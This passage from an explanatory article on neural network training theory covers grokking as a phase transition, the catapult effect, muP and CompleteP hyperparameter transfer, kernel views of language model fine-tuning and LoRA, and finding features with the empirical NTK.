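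The target is a linear function of one direction plus a cubic correction, and the analysis tracks each neuron's overlap with that direction. With little data, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. As data are added, the fluctuations grow along the useful direction, so some feature learning already occurs. At a critical point, overlaps close to +1 and −1 become as probable as overlaps near zero, and some neurons specialise while others don't. With still more data, all of them specialise. Physicists call this kind of change a first-order transition, and the mixed stage resembles water droplets forming in vapour.

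This model allows both gradual improvement and a sudden jump, but it describes the end of training and can't predict how long a network takes to reach it. Its main approximation also removes the gap between training and test error. The jump in features therefore resembles grokking, but the model doesn't reproduce the delay.

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, connect the amount of data to the delay before grokking. In their setting, early gradient steps learn nothing about certain directions of the target. Above a critical ratio of examples to input dimensions, the loss surface later curves downward along those directions, and gradient descent can follow. For a single neuron learning the square of one projection of the input, they predicted a critical ratio of about 6.0, which matched simulations. A run with 5,000 input dimensions and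 a ratio of 17.5 grokked. Closer to the critical ratio, the downward curvature is weaker, so the delay is longer. They proved that the curvature changes, but its link to later training rests on a heuristic argument and simulations.

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the modulus in modular addition to see how grokking changes with problem size. The measurements strongly favoured a true phase transition over a smooth change, but did not settle whether the transition is first-order.

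### Large learning rates and the catapult

As in the one-weight model, gradient descent on the squared loss becomes unstable if the learning rate η exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the largest kernel eigenvalue. A linearised model then diverges because the error along the top pattern changes sign and grows at every step.

A real network can survive because its kernel can shrink. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, call this the catapult effect. The network with one weight per layer, f = aw, is enough to show it. Take an input of 1 and a target of 0, so that the kernel is K = a² + w² and the loss is f²/2. Each step changes the weights to

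a − ηfw and w − ηfa

Training starts at a = 2 and w = 0.1, where K = 4.01. The linearised model is stable only for η below 0.499, so it is unstable at the table's value of η = 0.7.

| Step | a | w | Output | Loss | Kernel | Output, linearised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 4.01 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.99 | −0.18 | −0.36 | 0.06 | 3.98 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 3.87 | 0.65 |
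| 3 | 1.80 | −0.52 | −0.94 | 0.44 | 3.53 | −1.18 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 2.58 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 1.01 | −0.33 | −0.34 | 0.06 | 1.14 | −3.85 |
| 6 | 0.93 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.004 | 0.88 | 6.96 |
| 7 | 0.93 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.001 | 0.86 | −12.6 |

At first, w overshoots zero by more at each step, and the loss rises more than twentyfold. Each step also multiplies a by 1 − ηw², so the large swings in w shrink a. By step 4 the kernel is below 2/η = 2.86, and the error starts to shrink. With η = 0.4, training would have converged directly and the kernel would have barely changed, ending at about 3.95.

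For a two-layer linear network of width n whose output is divided by √n, Lewkowycz and colleagues derived the exact updates:

new f = (1 − ηK + η²f²/n) f

new K = K + (ηf²/n)(ηK − 4)

The kernel shrinks if ηK is below 4, where η is the learning rate and K is the initial kernel. Above 4, the kernel grows and training diverges. The catapult therefore occurs at learning rates between 2/K and 4/K.

The width enters only through f²/n, so the table also describes a network of width 25 with all the outputs multiplied by 5. The kernel changes noticeably only once the output has grown to about √n, which takes longer in a wider network. If the output starts at about 1 and grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, this takes about four steps at n = 100, eight at n = 10,000 and 12 at n = 1,000,000. Even a very wide network in the NTK scaling can therefore leave the kernel regime after a number of steps proportional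 to log n.

Lewkowycz and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a fully connected network on MNIST and a large residual network on CIFAR-10. When the learning rate η was below 2/λ, where λ is the largest initial eigenvalue, that eigenvalue stayed nearly constant. When η was above 2/λ, the loss rose for fewer than ten steps and the eigenvalue then settled below 2/η. ReLU networks could be trained at learning rates up to about 12/λ, three times the limit in the linear model. The experiments used the squared loss, but *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) describes a similar effect for deep linear classifiers with logistic loss.

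A catapult doesn't necessarily lead to lasting feature learning. Lewkowycz and colleagues linearised a one-hidden-layer network again after ten steps, when the catapult was over. For learning rates up to about 4/λ, this new linear model matched the network's final accuracy. The catapult had changed the network's kernel, but training was almost lazy afterwards.

Large learning rates often improved test accuracy, but part of that advantage came from comparing networks after the same number of steps, which leaves those with small learning rates less trained. When Lewkowycz and colleagues held the product of learning rate and number of steps fixed, the residual network still did best at learning rates above 2/λ. A smaller convolutional network did equally well above and below this threshold.

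## Language models: rich pretraining and nearly linear fine-tuning

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a network with random initial weights learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, the pretrained network trains on a much smaller set of examples of a particular task. Pretraining appears to be rich, since it reshaped entire weight matrices in the language models that Lauditi and colleagues examined. Fine-tuning on a simple task can change a model so little that its linearisation around the pretrained weights predicts most of the result.

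### Reusing a small model's learning rate

Training a very large model many times to find a good learning rate would be too expensive. μP, which keeps features changing at any width, lets engineers tune the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) on a narrow model and reuse them on a wide one. Researchers call this hyperparameter transfer. Simon and colleagues list it as one way theory has begun to help practitioners, although they say theory still plays little role in everyday training.

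The rule for hidden layers depends on the optimiser. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, moves every weight by about the learning rate η at each step. A neuron adds up n inputs, and the weight changes tend to line up with those inputs, so the neuron's total input changes by about ηn. μP therefore makes η proportional to 1/n, a rule that Yi (2026), in *MuCon*, sets out together with its extension to depth. (Plain gradient descent needs no such correction in these layers because their gradients already shrink with width.)

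Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.004, which gives ηn ≈ 1. At width 4,096, the same rate would give ηn ≈ 16, and training would probably diverge. Dividing the rate by 16 brings ηn back to about 1.

Settings tuned on a narrow model transfer to a wide one only if the features change by about the same amount at every width. Under the NTK parameterisation, the features can change a lot in the narrow model and hardly at all in the wide one, in which case an engineer would be tuning a rich network to choose settings for a lazy one.

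This explanation is incomplete. The same base learning rate suits wide and narrow models, even though wide models reach a lower loss and so can't train identically. Lauditi and colleagues say there is still no complete theory of this combination. They cite a proposal by Ghosh and others that a few dominant directions in the weight updates settle before the loss does. Those directions could then determine the largest stable learning rate at every width, while the extra improvement in wide models comes from weaker directions.

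### Why very deep networks can have lazy layers

Large models are also deeper than small ones, and μP says nothing about depth. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each token has a vector of activations called the residual stream. The network's blocks read this vector one after another and add their outputs to it:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + L^(−a) F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here L is the number of blocks and the exponent a controls how much each block contributes. Ordinary μP has a = 0.

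At initialisation, the blocks' contributions have random signs, so L contributions of size L^(−a) add up to about √L · L^(−a). This sum doesn't grow with depth if a is at least ½. During training, the blocks all change in ways that reduce the same errors, so their changes add up without cancelling. Each block should therefore change the stream by about 1/L.

Suppose that each block multiplies by two weights, F(h) = W₂W₁h, and that training changes them by ΔW₂ and ΔW₁. The block's contribution changes by

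L^(−a) (W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁) h + L^(−a) ΔW₂ΔW₁h

The first term is the linearised block's change. For it to be about 1/L, each weight has to change by about L^(a−1). The second term is then about L^(a−2), so the ratio of the second to the first is L^(a−1). With 64 blocks, ignoring constant factors:

| | a = ½ | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on each block | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Change in each weight | 1/8 | 1 |
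| First-order change per block | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Second-order change per block | 1/512 | 1/64 |
| Second-order relative to first-order | 1/8 | 1 |

When a is below 1, the second-order part vanishes as the network gets deeper, and each block behaves like its own linearisation. When a = 1, the second-order part stays as large as the first-order part at any depth. When a is above 1, the weights would have to change more as depth increased, and the blocks' outputs would grow.

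In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this ratio and simulated the two-weight model. With a = ½, the blocks approached their linearisations at a rate of 1/√L, as predicted. The argument extends to attention blocks and to the small multilayer networks between them. It requires at least two trained matrices in a block, because a block with only one is linear in its weights at every depth.

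A network of lazy blocks can still learn features. If each of 64 blocks changes the stream by 1/64 of its current size in the same direction, the changes compound to a factor of (1 + 1/64)^64 ≈ 2.7, whereas linearising the whole network would give only 2. The whole network is therefore rich, even though each block's output changes almost linearly with that block's own weights during training. Dey and colleagues use the term "complete feature learning" for the stricter condition that no layer becomes lazy with respect to any of the weights before it, and they call the parameterisation with a = 1 CompleteP.

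### The CompleteP experiments

Dey and colleagues tested these rules on transformers that predicted text from SlimPajama, a mixture of web pages, academic writing and code. They tuned the learning rate and initial weights on a model with two layers, then reused the settings on models with up to 128 layers, about as many as the 126 in Llama 3 405B. With the standard parameterisation, with μP and with a = ½, the best settings changed as the models got deeper. They stayed nearly constant only with a = 1, which was also the only choice whose loss improved consistently with depth without retuning.

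Those models all trained on 300 million tokens. Developers normally give larger models more data, so the next experiments trained models of 75 million to 1.9 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. With this much data, all the parameterisations were less sensitive to the learning rate, but a = 1 still gave the lowest losses. The table compares two shapes from the largest group, each with about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back.

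| Model and measure | μP | a = ½ | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984: loss | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| Computation saved relative to μP | – | −19.6% | 11.8% |
| Average accuracy on other tasks | 54.3% | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| 179 layers, width 832: loss | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |
| Computation saved relative to μP | – | −23.7% | 34.4% |
| Average accuracy on other tasks | 52.0% | 50.1% | 54.3% |

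The 32-layer shape was the most efficient one tested at this size, so 11.8% is the more relevant saving for someone free to choose the shape. The larger saving matters when the hardware suits deep, narrow models, for example because it can hold only one layer in memory at a time. With a = 1, a model whose width was only about 12 times its depth came within 1% of the best loss, while under μP the width had to be about 39 times the depth. In smaller models trained on 200 tokens per parameter, a = 1 again gave the lowest loss.

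It is hard to tell how much of this is due to laziness. Dey and colleagues attribute μP's growing disadvantage in deep models to settings that no longer suit those models, so a deep μP model tuned at its own depth might close part of the gap. Changing a also changes how much the blocks contribute at the start, how the learning rates scale, and whether the blocks become lazy. The researchers offer laziness as a heuristic explanation, and the experiments are consistent with it but don't isolate its effect. The savings are also estimated from curves fitted to three model sizes, the largest hundreds of times smaller than the biggest Llama model.

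The best exponent was already in dispute. In 2023 Greg Yang, Dingli Yu and two colleagues had used a heuristic about the diversity of features across layers to argue that a = ½ works best in practice and that hyperparameters cannot truly transfer across depth at any a. Setting a = 1 does make the layers less diverse at initialisation. The random contributions of 64 blocks add up to only about 1/8 of the stream, so all the layers start with very similar activations, whereas with a = ½ the contributions add up to about the size of the stream itself. In 2024 Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan found that a = 1 allows better learning in the limit of great depth, and two of the three went on to work on CompleteP. The 2025 experiments are strong evidence that hyperparameters can transfer across depth, at least for this kind of transformer and up to 128 layers, but weaker evidence that a = 1 is best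 for every architecture.

### Does fine-tuning follow the pretrained model's kernel?

Fine-tuning a model with 100 million weights on a few dozen examples often works well, though it might be expected to overfit badly. This is less surprising if the pretrained model stays close to its linearisation, because fine-tuning then amounts to kernel regression with features learned in pretraining. Wei and others found in 2022 that such a kernel came within six percentage points of fine-tuning on several image recognition tasks.

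*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a model pretrained to fill in missing words. The researchers used 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class and five random training sets for each task and size. They computed the kernel from the model's gradients at its pretrained weights.

How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended heavily on how the task was presented. In standard fine-tuning, a new classifier on top of the model replaces its word predictions. In prompt-based fine-tuning, the model fills in a blank instead. For example, a film review is followed by "It was" and a blank, and the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" decide the answer. On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by as much as 16 points without prompts, it came within about three points with them.

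The table shows test accuracy for some of the prompted tasks, using stochastic gradient descent for the fine-tuning.

| Task | Fine-tuned, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuned, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (MR) | 83.2% | 84.7% | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Topic of news stories (AG News) | 84.2% | 82.1% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 80.3% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 77.8% |
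| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 65.7% | 57.8% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 62.1% | 60.1% | 72.8% | 67.3% |

Malladi and colleagues counted a task as solved if the kernel reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance, and it solved 12 of the 14 tasks by that measure. It occasionally outperformed fine-tuning, perhaps because kernel regression can give unusual examples less weight. On SNLI and QNLI, the kernel fell further behind with more data, so the agreement between the kernel and fine-tuning may be partly due to the small number of examples.

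To check whether fine-tuning followed the kernel, they also measured the training itself. Eight tasks met their criteria for kernel behaviour, but those criteria were lenient. The linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries could change by an average relative distance of up to 2, so a kernel that doubled during fine-tuning would have passed. "Nearly linear" therefore describes these eight tasks only loosely.

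The separate measurement was needed because a kernel can solve a task even when fine-tuning does not follow the kernel. This happened with news topic classification when the model was fine-tuned with Adam. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have been enough for this task, but that the rate with the best accuracy was larger and took the model out of the kernel regime.

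### Why a good prompt helps, and where the explanation fails

Malladi and colleagues use a theorem to explain the role of prompts. They assume that a suitable prompt turns the task into a special case of pretraining, which an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve perfectly. The error signal at the start of fine-tuning then goes to zero as the width grows. If the model's output also stays bounded and can still change, fine-tuning follows the linearised model. A new classifier doesn't satisfy the assumption, because it starts with large errors no matter how good the pretrained model is.

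This agrees with the ratio κ, which is proportional to the initial error and predicts lazy training when it is small. A pretrained model that nearly solves the task starts with little error, which lowers κ.

Several of the failed tasks had poor prompts. The prompt for classifying questions by type was only a colon, and the SNLI prompt put "Maybe" between two sentences, which often produced ungrammatical text. But the model's starting accuracy doesn't predict the failures well. Before any fine-tuning, the model did much better than chance on SNLI, where the kernel performed badly, and close to chance on RTE, another implication task, where the kernel performed well. Malladi and colleagues call the behaviour of these tasks a deeper mystery.

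They also had to adapt the kernel to Adam. Because Adam's early steps depend only on the signs of the gradients, a step on example x' changes the output at x in proportion to

∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x'))

which is not symmetric in x and x', so ordinary kernel regression doesn't apply. A symmetric version with signs on both gradients usually gave similar results. On question types with 16 examples per class, though, it reached 58% and the asymmetric one only 23%, probably because of the unusual method needed to solve the asymmetric problem.

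All of this evidence comes from one fairly small model and from classification with few examples. The theorem also covers models that predict the next token, but the experiments did not test them. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) uses the approximation to estimate how much each training example contributes to a language model's predictions. It replaces fine-tuning with regression on the pretrained model's kernel, which avoids a great deal of repeated training, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on how closely the kernel approximates fine-tuning on the task in question.

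### A linear finish after a rich start

Nearly linear fine-tuning does not support the kernel theory of learning from scratch, because pretraining produced the kernel that fine-tuning uses. The model f(w) = w² shows how one network can train richly and then lazily. It starts at w = 0.1, is pretrained to output 1, and is then fine-tuned to output 1.1.

| Stage | Initial error | κ at the start | Weight, start to end | Growth of the kernel |
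|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.99 | 49.5 | 0.1 to 1 | 100-fold |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 to 1.049 | 10% |

The second stage is lazy because the error is small and pretraining has made the gradient ten times as large. A kernel computed at w = 0.1 would describe neither stage correctly. Like the kernel after pretraining, the after-kernels of image networks are useful because they contain what earlier training learned.

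Starting from a pretrained model makes lazy training possible but does not guarantee it. Fine-tuning should become less linear when the new task is very different from anything in pretraining, because there is then a larger error to remove.

### Low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune only a small addition to each weight matrix. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the pretrained n × n matrix W stays frozen and training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. With n = 4,096 and rank k = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 weights per matrix instead of 16.8 million. A starts at random values and B starts at zero, so their product initially adds nothing to W.

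Malladi and colleagues used the kernel to explain why so few weights are enough. At the start, the gradient with respect to A is zero because B is zero, and the gradient with respect to B is the gradient with respect to W multiplied by the random matrix A. The tangent kernel consists of inner products of gradients, which random projections approximately preserve if k is large enough (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). The adapter's kernel is therefore close to the full model's, up to a constant factor. If full fine-tuning is lazy, the adapter should reach nearly the same function, and the two did perform similarly on several prompted tasks. The argument does not explain how adapters work on tasks where full fine-tuning leaves the kernel regime.

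More recent measurements on larger models also bear on the question. Liao and Yu (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates*, split an adapter's output on an activation vector z into two parts. If A₀ is the initial value of A and ΔA its change during training, then

BAz = BA₀z + BΔAz

B starts at zero, so its value during training equals its change from initialisation. The first part is linear in the changes and the second is a product of two changes, as in the residual block. In Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3-8B, the first part dominated under the standard initialisation.

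One would expect this if the adapters trained almost linearly, but it is not a direct test. The layers after an adapter can respond nonlinearly to its output, and Liao and Yu did not set out to compare the models with their linearisations. They regard the first part as unwanted noise because it passes through random directions unrelated to the task. Raising the learning rate of B can speed up adaptation, but it amplifies this noise along with the useful signal.

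Their remedy is to shrink the typical entry of A₀ from 1/√n to 1/n, a 64-fold reduction for n = 4,096. In their tests, the second part then dominated, and training stayed stable over a wider range of learning rates.

An adapter is a two-layer linear network inside a larger model, and its layers start out very unequal, so the network with one weight per layer shows the effect of shrinking A₀. Suppose the product ba has to reach 0.01, with b starting at zero. The tangent kernel a² + b² grows by 0.02% if a starts at 1, but about 200-fold if a starts at 0.01. In this simple case, the smaller initialisation turns a lazy adapter into a rich one. It is uncertain how closely a real adapter follows this case, because Liao and Yu's analysis assumes that the number of training steps grows more slowly than √n and that the updates to A line up with the inputs. The updates do not always line up this way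 when training uses batches of examples.

### Looking for features in the kernel

If the tangent kernel at the end of training contains what the network has learned, its eigenvectors might reveal individual features. This would help mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes internally. Jennifer Lin pursued this idea in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*. She explains in *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* that she uses the kernel computed after training because realistic networks are usually not lazy. She relies on the conjecture that this kernel can sometimes approximate the network's learned function even outside the lazy regime.

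A small example shows how a feature could appear. Take four inputs, two from each of two grammatical classes. Before training, suppose each input has a kernel value of 4 with itself and 2 with every other input. The eigenvalue is 10 for the pattern that treats all inputs alike and 2 for every pattern that sums to zero, including the one that separates the classes. Suppose training then changes the kernel value to 3 between different inputs of the same class and 1 between inputs of different classes, while each input's value with itself stays at 4. The eigenvalues become 9, 5, 1 and 1. The feature now has its own eigenvector, which is +1 on one class and −1 on the other, and its eigenvalue of 5 is separated by a gap from the rest.

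Similarly, in networks trained on modular addition, the kernel's leading eigenvectors aligned with the periodic patterns the networks use to solve the task, and the alignment rose fastest near the onset of grokking. Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using passages from simple children's stories. The kernel's leading directions matched parts of speech and other grammatical features better than those found by principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which the model's activations vary most. This result is encouraging but limited, since it covers one small model and features chosen in advance.

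Lin next tried to explain the modular-addition result theoretically, to see whether it might hold more widely. She focused on two observations. A gap opened in the kernel's eigenvalues after the network had learned its features, and the eigenvectors rotated towards those features during learning. Silent alignment in linear networks is a simple version of both. For modular arithmetic, she worked through an existing mean-field theory of networks trained with noise until they reach equilibrium, and did a new analysis of how the features develop during training. Lin described this work in November in *Progress Report* (2026) and announced that she was giving lower priority to using the kernel to search for features.
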